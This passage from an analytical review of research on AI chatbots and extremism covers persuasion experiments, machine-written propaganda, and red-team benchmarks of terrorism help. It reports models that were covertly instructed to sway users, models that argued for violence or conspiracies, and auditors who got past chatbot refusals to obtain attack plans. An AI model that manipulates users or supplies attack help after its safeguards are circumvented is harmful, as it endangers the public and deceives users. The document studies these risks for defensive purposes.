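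Effects also vary with how settled people's opinions are. Smithsonian Magazine reports that chatbots moved voters' ratings of candidates by about ten points in Canada and Poland before the 2025 elections, but by less in the 2024 US presidential race, where most voters presumably already had firm opinions of Donald Trump. Chatbots moved Americans' views on legalizing psychedelics, a subject most people have thought about less, by 10 to 14 points.

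### From opinions to action

An extremist movement gains little from people who agree with it but do nothing. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did after a conversation with a model. They recruited 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part twice, and had models urge them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the welfare of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant entered a name and email address and submitted the petition. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a control group that chatted about a neutral topic.

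Changing opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the second it was 0.18 across eight strategies, too few to distinguish that figure from zero. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A model free to combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

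An exploratory analysis suggests that this is because the conversation mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures it prompted came mainly from people who already had.

This finding matters for extremism because most sympathizers never do anything for the cause. If a chatbot mainly pushes people from agreement to action, it could do harm without converting anyone, and experiments that measure only opinions would miss its most dangerous effect. The finding also fits the cases described earlier, in which chatbots strengthened beliefs that people already held. But the researchers had not set out to test this, and other researchers should repeat the analysis before anyone relies on it heavily.

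Signing a petition is also very different from committing violence. It takes a minute and is legal, free and socially respectable. The persuasive effect may be weak when action takes more effort. In the same experiment, participants could click a button up to 100 times to raise money for the organization behind the petition, and the persuasive conversation added only 2.3 clicks. Even that effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out the child-poverty petition. An attack requires weeks of preparation and a willingness to kill and perhaps die, and nothing in these experiments shows that a conversation that persuades someone to sign a petition could persuade them to do that.

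Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind also measured behavior, in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. In some conversations they told Gemini 3 Pro to pursue a hidden goal using manipulative tactics, and in others they gave it only the goal. Control participants read one-sided information cards instead. The model changed both beliefs and behavior, including decisions about money, but the results differed between countries and subjects. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it persuaded, so counting manipulative phrases in a model's output is a poor way to measure the danger.

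### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these participants knew they were being asked to discuss a particular topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant much like the commercial ones and had people use it for four weeks. Then they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of these groups also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

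The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to a change in support of about 1 percentage point for the covert argument and about 21 points for the open conversation.

Low exposure is the obvious explanation. Only 60% of the covert group had even one conversation in which basic income came up, and getting that far took some effort. After five weeks the figure was about a third, so the researchers added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested money-related topics on the home page. If the covert instructions had no effect on the people who never met the subject, the whole effect came from the other 60%:

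0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD per exposed person

Velez and colleagues used a stricter definition of exposure, counting only conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. The covert instructions raised the share of people who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points, which gives an estimated effect of 0.068 standard deviations.

| Effect of covert argument | SD | As a share of the open conversation's 0.36 |
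|---|---|---|
| Per person assigned to it | 0.034 | 9% |
| Per person who met the subject | 0.057 | 16% |
| Per person who met the assigned argument | 0.068 | 19% |

Exposing everyone would therefore have raised the effect from 0.034 to about 0.057, closing only about 7% of the gap to 0.36. More conversations per person did not seem to increase the effect either. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but the effect on them was no larger.

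Two other differences probably matter more. The first is the strength of the argument. The assistant wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per covert conversation, against 212 in the open chat. The second is timing, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some covert remarks were weeks old when they measured the covert effect. In the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect survived a month, and in Velez and colleagues' side experiment on attitudes to social media, about 60% survived three weeks. At those rates, the open conversation's 0.36 SD would shrink to between 0.13 and 0.22, or roughly two to four times the covert effect per exposed person. This is a rough comparison across different topics and people, but it suggests that the tenfold difference overstates how much weaker covert persuasion is.

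Members of the covert group were also slightly more likely than the control group to think the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues had picked a subject that comes up in everyday talk about work and money, and on which opinions should move easily. Jihad or race war would come up much less often, and a chatbot that raised either unprompted would alarm most users.

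The experiment is therefore good evidence against the fear that somebody could quietly radicalize the public through a popular assistant. It is much weaker evidence about people who seek out an extremist chatbot, or who bring grievances to an ordinary one night after night. Those people expose themselves to the chatbot's influence by choice, and their conversations would be more like the experiment's open ones.

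### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Many extremist movements rely on conspiracy theories, so these are closer to extremist propaganda than the minimum wage is. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it.

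A version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary GPT-4o did nearly the same, so its safeguards made little difference. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, the increase in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while arguing against the theories stayed about as effective. In the *Science* study, by contrast, permission to fabricate added nothing. The results probably differ because a model can find true facts for either side of a tax debate, but it is hard to make an honest case that the moon landing was staged.

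The researchers also tested four newer models with their normal safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Safeguards against this kind of persuasion are therefore possible, but in early 2026 most leading developers had not built them.

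Private belief and public behavior differed here too. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theories cut the share of people willing to post in favor of one by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for them raised it by less than nine points with every model, and none of those increases was statistically significant. People may hold back for fear of looking foolish, and an extremist post is socially riskier than one about the moon landing. That restraint would be weaker in an anonymous forum where everyone agrees.

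Only one of these experiments measured support for political violence, and in it the model argued against conspiracy theories. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,042 people who held conspiratorial views about the murder of the American activist Charlie Kirk. They did this in September 2025, about a week after the murder. A conversation with a model lowered belief in the participant's own theory by 7.5 points compared with a chat about pets. The researchers then asked four questions about whether political violence, threats and harassment were ever justified. Average support was about 12 out of 100 in both groups.

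The lack of an effect on support for violence is hard to interpret, because support was already so low that it had little room to fall. The result does show that a model can change a belief about a political murder without any visible change in support for violence. Support had plenty of room to rise, but whether it would if a model argued the other way is a separate question.

### The experiment nobody has published

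No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for an extremist movement or for political violence. The main reason is ethical. Akbulut and colleagues write that researchers cannot defend causing real harm to participants, citing principles that a US commission set out in 1979, so they used mild outcomes as stand-ins for serious ones. For the same reason, the conspiracy researchers asked for mock posts instead of real ones, and required everyone who had heard a case for a conspiracy theory to have a second conversation that corrected it. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief to 5.8 points below its starting level.

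Even such a good correction doesn't by itself make a test of extremist persuasion acceptable, because 5.8 points is an average and doesn't guarantee that every participant recovered. Leaving one person more willing to kill would be a much more serious failure than the minor one of leaving someone who still believed in chemtrails.

Persuasion experiments on people are often unethical when the topic is harmful, so researchers have simulated the person instead. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) had models talk to other models that played skeptical users. Many leading models would often try to persuade the user, even on subjects such as joining a terrorist group. The study recorded only whether a model tried to persuade, so it is evidence about safeguards and not about the effect on a listener.

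Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, measured an effect, but on 3,309 simulated personas. One copy of a small Llama model played each persona and another tried to make its beliefs more extreme. Reinforcing a belief the persona already cared about worked better than promoting one it thought unimportant. This resembles the petition result, but there is good reason to doubt that it applies to people. After 30 turns, the personas had become more willing to go to war even for the unimportant beliefs, something few humans would do. Those beliefs came from a list that included the claim that mountains are more inspiring than beaches.

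The experiments on real people mostly cover those with moderate or uncertain views. Hackenburg and colleagues chose their first ten issues partly because public support for them was moderate, and the conspiracy study excluded anyone already convinced either way. Some evidence suggests that firmer opinions are harder to change. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which involved 336 people, those with more extreme views sometimes seemed to hold to them more stubbornly when a chatbot disagreed. This observation came from reading the conversations and is only suggestive. If it holds, a chatbot would find it as hard to win over a movement's opponents as to talk its members out of it.

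Even without ethical limits, the rarity of violence would make it hard to measure directly in an experiment. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would commit a political attack in a given year (an invented figure). In an experiment as large as the one in *Science*, split into two equal groups, the expected number of attackers in the control group would be about 0.4. If the conversation doubled the risk, the expected number in the other group would be about 0.8. No analysis could tell those apart, so researchers would have to measure something milder and argue about how it relates to violence.

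Researchers can run the experiment in the harmless direction, testing whether a chatbot reduces hostility. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats and Republicans spent five minutes with a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party. They then chose between talking to a real member of that party for three minutes and reflecting on death for three minutes. For *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), the researchers checked beforehand that their chatbot stayed civil with hostile users. Such experiments can show that a conversation reduces hostility, but not that a conversation meant to increase it would work equally well. In the conspiracy experiments, the effects in the two directions were about equally strong on private belief but very different on what people were willing to say in public.

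## Tests of machine-written extremist material

Researchers can't ethically try to radicalize people, but they can study the text a model would use to do it. Their tests measure four properties: fluency (the text reads as if a person wrote it), authenticity (people who know a movement well would take the text for the movement's own), persuasiveness (the text changes outsiders' minds) and willingness (the model agrees to write it). A text can have one of these without the rest. For example, a fluent essay in the style of a newspaper column would sound wrong to any regular reader of Islamic State magazines.

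The baseline for all of these tests is the large archive of magazines, sermons and manifestos that sympathizers can already repost for free. A model adds something only when they need new text, such as a comment on this week's news, a reply to a particular person, or a reworded article that a platform's filters won't recognize as a copy.

### Reading like a person

Most readers can no longer tell machine-written text from human writing. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of news articles and could not reliably distinguish human writing from the output of six models. This was true even of open-weight models with 7 billion parameters, which run on a good home computer. Expert annotators did much better in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), correctly identifying the origin of 87.6% of about 9,000 texts. But describing the telltale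 differences in the models' prompts fully or partly removed them in over half of cases.

Few readers of propaganda examine it that closely, so a propagandist can rely on a model for fluent text. But he could already get fluent text by copying a sermon. The harder test is whether a model can write like a member of the movement.

### Sounding like a member

Extremists use slurs, abbreviations and references that mark a person as one of them, and a small mistake can give an impostor away. Baele, Naserian and Katz (2025), in *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, tested whether a model could imitate the styles of Islamic State magazines and of forums for incels, men who call themselves "involuntary celibates" and typically blame women for their celibacy. The judges were academics who had published peer-reviewed research on the language of these texts, a stricter requirement than having studied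 the groups.

The researchers gave GPT-3 extra training on genuine texts, using only the time and resources an extremist group might have. According to CREST's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, a guide that draws on a 2022 working paper from the study, much of the output was junk that nobody would have believed, but a small minority was highly credible as it stood. Most of the rest became credible after someone who knew the jargon corrected minor errors, such as muddled geography.

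In the first task, the experts decided whether each text came from the Islamic State, without knowing that a model had written some of them. They attributed the fake paragraphs to the group 87% of the time and the genuine ones 86% of the time. In the second task, they knew some texts were machine-written, but they did only slightly better than guessing and had little confidence in their answers. The incel posts also received high credibility scores.

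The 86% is the baseline because a propagandist could have copied a genuine paragraph, which would have passed about as often as the model's, with no training, sorting or correcting. The model's paragraph was new, but that helps only a propagandist who needs new text. Whether the model saved labor depends on how long the sorting and correcting took.

That work has probably become easier since, because CREST noted that GPT-3's longer texts needed more correction, and newer models keep long texts coherent. The extra training may also matter less now. Baele and Brace (2024), in *AI Extremism*, argued that standard models struggle to sound authentic partly because developers usually remove extremist material from the training data. The removal is incomplete, since *Beyond the pale* (2026) estimated that at least one in 2,000 documents in a sample of training data was extremist. At that rate, a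 billion documents would include half a million extremist ones, although the estimate is rough because the sample contained so few extremist documents. McGuffie and Newhouse had already found that a few examples were enough to make GPT-3 write consistently within an ideology, but a text can have the right ideology and still sound to members as if an outsider wrote it.

Forum members also judge newcomers on more than a single paragraph. VOX-Pol's *Between Suspicion and Selection* describes an incel forum that meets newcomers with constant hostility and shows their usernames in gray until they have made 500 posts. A program could easily write 500 posts, but it would also have to withstand members' questioning, and the expert survey did not test whether it could.

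A forum that doesn't screen its members is easier to fool. In 2022 the AI engineer and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a model on three years of posts from a racist board on the anonymous site 4chan, then used a bot to post tens of thousands of the model's messages there. According to Baele and Brace, the genuine users could not understand why their board had suddenly become so popular. They noticed the number of posts before they noticed anything wrong with the writing. The stunt had no control group, but it tested the messages on real members of the board, while the survey relied on academics.

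### Staying in character

A recruiter who chats with sympathizers needs a consistent personality as well as the right vocabulary. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested whether small models can maintain such a personality on consumer hardware, where no company can see what they write. He gave four models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, eight personas ranging from far left to far right, each with a set tone and style, such as aggressive and sarcastic. The models wrote 11,520 replies to discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views.

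Another model scored how well each reply matched its persona's style, tone and politics. The four models' typical scores were between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, and the choice of persona affected the results more than the choice of model. The models never refused to reply. Depending on the model, 42% to 64% of the far-left and far-right replies to an original post counted as extreme, and the share rose to between 69% and 85% for replies to a counter-argument.

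No people read the replies, and the judge was a copy of one of the four models being tested. The judge doesn't seem to have favored replies from its own model, which got the lowest scores for matching the persona. A bigger limitation is that each reply was separate. The test shows that a model can play the same character across 180 topics, but not that it could keep up that character with one person for weeks, as Wanndy did on Telegram. The lack of refusals is also weak evidence about safeguards, because the personas only argued about politics and never recruited for a violent group.

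The aggressive, sarcastic far-right persona produced extreme replies at least 94% of the time with every model. The empathetic, analytical one did so only 37% to 67% of the time, and its scores varied most from topic to topic. Some of that gap comes from the measure, which rewards forceful language. Still, the small models may have been worst at playing the persona most useful to recruiters, who tend to win trust by being friendly and patient.

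### Persuading outsiders

The best-known comparison between a model and real propaganda is *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that probably had Iranian or Russian state backing, and summed up each one's main claim in a sentence, such as that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. GPT-3 then wrote three articles on each topic from a prompt that included a sentence or two from the original article and three other propaganda pieces as examples of style. Participants said whether they agreed with the claims, some after reading an article and some without reading one.

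| What people read | Agreed with the claim | Compared with real propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% | −23.0 points |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% | −3.9 |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% | −1.8 |
| GPT-3, with better-written instructions | 46.4% | −1.0 |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% | 0 |
| GPT-3, with better-written instructions and the best of three articles | 52.7% | +5.3 |

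GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive compared with reading nothing, with an effect of 19.1 points. This was slightly less than the 23 points for the original propaganda, which can be copied for free, or 83% of its effect. A little human editing narrowed the gap enough that it was no longer statistically significant.

The 52.7% figure may be too high. Goldstein and colleagues used readers' responses to choose the best of three articles on each topic, and the top scorer usually owes part of its score to chance. A propagandist would have to choose an article before publishing, without those responses, or pay for a survey.

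The human-written originals were also weak competition. They contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy. Goldstein pointed out in Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* that the topics were foreign-policy questions on which many people have no firm opinion. Supporting an extremist movement is a much bigger step for a reader than agreeing with a claim about sanctions.

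Later research has used stronger models and better human writers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a study of 25,982 people in which model-written messages moved opinion on policy issues by 9 points and human-written ones by 8. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 against professional persuaders on 4,955 people. GPT-4 matched the experts overall and beat them on some issues. Telling it to write as a Democrat or a Republican made it little more persuasive, which suggests that imitating a group's voice matters less for persuading the public than for passing as a member of the group.

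*Generative propaganda*, a study of a Russian-backed website, comes closest to measuring what a working propagandist gained from AI. The researchers showed people articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the site began using AI tools. The site published far more afterward, with no loss of credibility or persuasiveness, according to Dolan (2025) in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*. The gain was therefore in quantity, which would help extremists who lack writers. But more articles do not guarantee more readers, for the reasons given in the argument about scarce attention.

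### Agreeing to write it

A persuasive model is useful to a recruiter only if it complies with the recruiter's requests. In 2025, Kowal and colleagues, from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI and several universities, tested whether models would try to convince a user of a statement when told to. GPT-4o played the user, who strongly disagreed at first. Another copy of GPT-4o classified each message as an attempt to persuade if it appeared intended to shape the user's beliefs or actions, whether or not it succeeded. The 600 statements ranged from harmless opinions about cake to 100 that encouraged violence, mass murder, torture, human trafficking or the sexual abuse of children.

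Every model argued for the harmless statements, but the models differed greatly on the 100 most harmful ones. The later figures in the table come from an update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Attempts on the most harmful statements |
|---|---|
| **Tested in 2025** | |
| GPT-4o | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Opus | about 30% |
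| o3, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 8B | close to zero |
| **Tested by February 2026** | |
| GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 | close to zero |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with little reasoning before it answers | about 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with more reasoning | about 25% |

GPT-4o always refused when the researchers asked for direct help with the same harmful acts, yet it would often try to talk somebody else into them. Its developers had apparently trained it to recognize a dangerous request from the user but not a dangerous message to a third person. The results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that developers can close this gap, but Google's results show that it can reopen in a later model. After FAR.AI reported its findings, the rate of such attempts fell by more than 50 percentage points in a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade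 into Harmful Topics*). Gemini 3 Pro then had the highest rate in the table when it did little reasoning, so one model's rate is poor evidence about its successor's.

The automated judging was reasonably sound. Three researchers labeled a sample of messages, and their majority label matched the automated judge's 84% of the time, or 77% on the most harmful statements. When five different models judged the same GPT-4o conversations, their estimates of GPT-4o's rate of attempts ranged from 56% to 65%.

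We can learn less about terrorism from the test than its publicity suggests. The example that drew the most attention was Gemini 2.5 Pro urging a user to join the Islamic State, but the published breakdown doesn't include a separate rate for terrorist recruitment. The average is a poor guide to any one subject, because GPT-4o's rates ranged from 48% for mass murder to 91% for torture.

The study also did not measure whether the models' attempts to persuade succeeded. It counted a weak argument the same as a strong one because its automated judge could not grade finer differences in strength. Kowal and colleagues reply that even a small success rate on a subject like terrorism could do serious harm. That is a good reason for models to refuse, but it does not establish how large the danger is.

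Even if one model refuses every request, a propagandist can still use other models or existing propaganda. *Reproducing FAR.AI's study on LLMs*, a small replication by Begmuratov, found that four open-weight models argued for conspiracy theories 85% to 100% of the time. Refusals matter most for conversation, because someone who is refused a leaflet can copy an old one, but existing propaganda can't answer a doubter's questions.

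### What machine text might cost a group

Baele and Brace predict that using AI text will have two drawbacks for groups, besides the risk of lower quality. The first, which they call a "legitimacy hazard", is that a cleric or ideologue who secretly publishes machine-written work may lose his authority if exposed. The danger is greatest for groups whose standing rests on religious learning, so they expect the Islamic State to keep human authors for doctrine and poetry and to leave lesser material, such as supporters' social media posts, to models. A group that is losing ground may take more risks, though.

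The second cost is "authenticity depletion", which can happen without a scandal. A group that relies too heavily on synthetic material may start to seem hollow, even to followers who care little about scholarship, and those followers may leave for a rival that seems more genuine.

Both predictions are plausible, but the evidence is thin and some of it points against them. Exposure is certainly possible. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, analyzed 2,646 French articles from a pro-Russian campaign and found signs that models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families had written them. The effect of exposure on an audience is less clear. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment with that result. If readers are as easily persuaded by text they know is machine-written, exposure may do a group little harm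 among outsiders, but followers who regard a text as religious guidance could react very differently.

Baele and Brace's main example is an online campaign for the Islamist preacher Muhammad Qasim, which used fake endorsements from well-known scholars. They say it shows how AI-made propaganda loses legitimacy and authenticity, but they don't measure that loss. The campaign's three main hashtags had over 540 million views on TikTok, but this doesn't refute their claim, because people can watch a video without believing it. During the Dublin riots of November 2023, far-right accounts shared obviously fake AI images of muscular Irishmen. The images were meant to raise morale, which they could do without anyone thinking they were real. People may expect more sincerity from a sermon than from images like these, though.

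A direct test would give sympathizers the same sermon, tell half of them that a machine wrote it, and compare how much authority each half granted it. Without such a test, we can only guess how large both drawbacks are. Copying existing sermons avoids them, because a famous preacher's sermon keeps his authority however often people repost it. A new sermon from a model starts with no authority unless the group lies about who wrote it.

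## Tests of what chatbots supply when asked to help with violence

Someone planning an attack needs advice that fits his own target and abilities, whereas a propagandist can copy an old sermon. Testers check whether chatbots would give such tailored advice by sending them requests an attacker might make and grading the answers.

In 2024, Gabriel Weimann and colleagues sent five platforms 2,250 direct and indirect requests related to terrorism. XGuard, a 2025 benchmark, used 3,840 prompts about recruitment, propaganda, tactics and attack instructions. Heath (2026) reports in *Closing the Gap* that safeguards failed at meaningful rates in both. Models have changed so much since 2024 that the older study is now mainly of historical interest.

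### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

The most informative recent test is the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works against terrorist activity online, launched it on July 1, 2026, with the press release *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). The testers listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tried 26 of them on 27 models. Of these models, 23 were open-weight, including two that outsiders had altered to remove the safeguards.

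Each test consisted of one question in English and one answer. The testers didn't follow up, argue with a refusal or try to trick the model. Some prompts stated an intention to cause harm, some gave no harmful purpose, and some were written as if by a researcher.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Responses giving usable help beyond an ordinary web search | about a third |
| Full refusals | 57% |
| Responses that warned the user and then answered anyway | 15% |
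| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user claimed to be doing research | 42% |
| Refusals on explosives | about 80% |
| Refusals on knives, improvised chemical weapons and getting firearms | about a third |
| Compliance by the two builds without safeguards | 89% and 100% |

Counting refusals can mislead. Because 15% of answers began with a warning but were not full refusals, a grader who read only the opening sentence would have reported a refusal rate of 72% instead of 57%. Although 43% of responses were not full refusals, only about a third of all responses gave usable help, so roughly a quarter of the answers that got past the safeguards were of little use.

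The effect of the stated purpose matters most for judging the safeguards. Developers want a model to help a real researcher and refuse a terrorist, but the model can't check which one is typing. A plotter has no reason to tell the truth, so 42% is a better guide than 17% to what he would get. The benchmark doesn't measure how making models stricter would affect honest users. Every question in it was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have ranked first.

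### How much weight the numbers can bear

Accounts of the benchmark cite a figure of nearly 2,500, which is the number of graded responses. Tech Against Terrorism called them prompts in its press release, but putting 2,500 prompts to each of 27 models would have produced about 67,500 answers. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports more than 2,300 requests and a usable answer rate of 32%.

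That leaves about 90 responses per model, barely one for each combination of topic and stated purpose. If a model gave usable help 30% of the time, chance could move its measured rate about nine percentage points in either direction. Claude, made by Anthropic, and Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind, but the order of models with such similar results means little. The gap between ordinary models and the two altered builds is far too large to be due to chance.

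Those two builds also raise the average. Suppose that each model gave the same number of responses and that the altered builds' usable help matched their compliance, an average of 94.5%. Removing them would lower the headline figure from 32% to 27%:

(27 × 32% − 89% − 100%) ÷ 25 = 27%

The same calculation raises the share of full refusals from 57% to about 61%. If some of the altered builds' answers were useless, the headline figure would fall by less. The headline figure and 27% are both worrying, but 27% better describes models as their developers released them. That figure counts every model equally, regardless of how many people use it, so it doesn't measure how often a typical user would get help.

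The overall refusal rate also depends on which topics are tested. Suppose models refuse 80% of questions on some topics and a third of questions on the rest. If three-quarters of a test's questions came from the first group, the overall refusal rate would be 68%. If only a quarter did, it would be 45%. The 26 categories are about a sixth of the 152 on the testers' list, and the average across the full list might be quite different.

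The testers describe their results as a lower bound, because real users can rephrase a question or keep asking. This is reasonable for any one model and question, since a second attempt can only add to what the user gets. But the average might not be higher with a different set of models and topics.

### The comparison with web search

Unlike most tests of refusal, this one has a baseline. For each prompt, the testers used software to run equivalent web searches and gather what a competent person could find in public sources in a comparable time. They then graded how much further the model's answer went. By this measure, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about explosives or about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond what was publicly available. Nine went further and gave accurate, usable technical instructions, including some for making explosives.

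This is a serious attempt to answer the objection that the information is already public, but it compares two texts rather than two people, one with a model and one without. Models are trained mostly on public text, so an answer that "exceeds" public information often contains facts that a longer search would have found. Part of the measured uplift is therefore time saved. Adam Hadley, who directs the group behind the benchmark, conceded to DW that a determined person will eventually find most information, but said that models change the speed, ease and completeness of the search.

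The result also depends on how good the automated searcher was. A weak one would make the models look more helpful than they are. A very good one might find more than a frightened teenager would with a search engine, so the comparison would understate what a model adds for him. Repeating the searches with real people would show whether the comparison overstates or understates the models' help.

Grading is harder to assess. The press release doesn't identify the graders or report how often they agreed, and deciding whether an answer is "usable" takes judgment. The testers say that confident nonsense doesn't count as uplift, but they mention checking accuracy only for explosives and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. On other topics, a plausible but wrong answer could have passed as help. The count of 15 models is also weak evidence of how often a user would get a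 usable answer, because a model had to give only one to be counted.

### A stricter pass mark

In October 2026 the same group published a larger test, with hundreds of requests to more than 130 models. In some prompts the user began by saying he was a terrorist who intended mass harm. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

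Such a strict rule is reasonable, since one complete answer may be all an attacker needs, but it makes the failure rate hard to interpret. If a model gives harmful help on 1% of dangerous questions, it has a 63% chance of failing a test with 100 of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63), even though a user who asked one question would almost always get a refusal. So if three in five models failed, it doesn't follow that models helped with 60% of the questions.

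Kitson (2026) reported in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* that every model with its safeguards removed also failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 in its original form and about three without its safeguards. Meta replied that it tests its systems rigorously and that its terms prohibit illegal use. Other researchers defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

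A score of three means that the altered Llama model would answer almost anything, but the score doesn't measure how good the answers were. Llama 3.1 8B is small and, by 2026 standards, old, and removing a model's safeguards can make it less capable. A plotter needs a model that complies and gives useful answers, so tests should score compliance and quality separately. The only evidence the testers found of extremist organizations using such altered models was a single extremist chatbot.

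### When the tester keeps trying

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tried much harder to get help in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). In the spring of 2026, its staff posed as ordinary users of the four most popular chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok). They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bombing and two to one about the electrical grid. All four chatbots at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account. The staff used common techniques to get around these safeguards and had an attack plan from each chatbot in less than 12 hours.

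They then asked experts which parts of the plans they could safely check, and checked those parts through research, surveillance and interviews. They judged the information good enough to plan and carry out an attack. This is the strongest evidence here that a user who persists can get past a leading commercial chatbot's refusal and receive sound information. But with only one scenario per chatbot, it can't show how often persistence works or which chatbot is safest.

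According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), the companies acknowledged that people could extract dangerous information from their products, but objected that the auditors had no control group to show whether a search engine would have produced the same material. The companies also said they had strengthened their safeguards since the tests. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said the auditors' paid American account had a lower risk profile and different moderation rules.

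The missing control group is a fair criticism of any claim about uplift, but it doesn't affect the finding that the safeguards failed, which is what the auditors set out to test. SpaceXAI's reply is less convincing, because a would-be attacker in the United States can also buy a subscription.

One company locked the auditors' account, but only after its chatbot had provided the information. A real plotter would still have left a record that might lead to his arrest, and such tests don't measure that risk.

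### Harmless questions from an alarming user

Other testers have asked for information that is dangerous only because of who wants it. In *Killer Apps*, a March 2026 report, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten popular chatbots using accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys. The researchers based their 18 scenarios on real kinds of attack in the United States and Europe, and signaled an interest in violence before asking for practical help. Eight of the ten chatbots were willing to assist, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attacker. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, ended some advice about rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

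Even Claude refused in only 49 of 72 cases, or 68%, according to Gizmodo. In one of them, the user asked about revenge on bullies, school stabbings and the layout of a particular school, then asked where to buy a knife. Claude refused, citing that pattern of questions, and offered sources of help. Meta and Microsoft said they had since made fixes.

A shop's address is easy to find, so a chatbot that supplies it adds almost nothing to the user's ability. Refusing still matters, because it interrupts someone who has just revealed what he intends, whereas a search engine would list the shops. These results are good evidence of whether chatbots detect danger, but they are poor evidence of uplift. The same applies to some of the topics on which models scored worst in the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. Models may refuse questions about knives less often partly because the answers are ordinary,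 but that wouldn't explain the equally low refusal rate for improvised chemical weapons.

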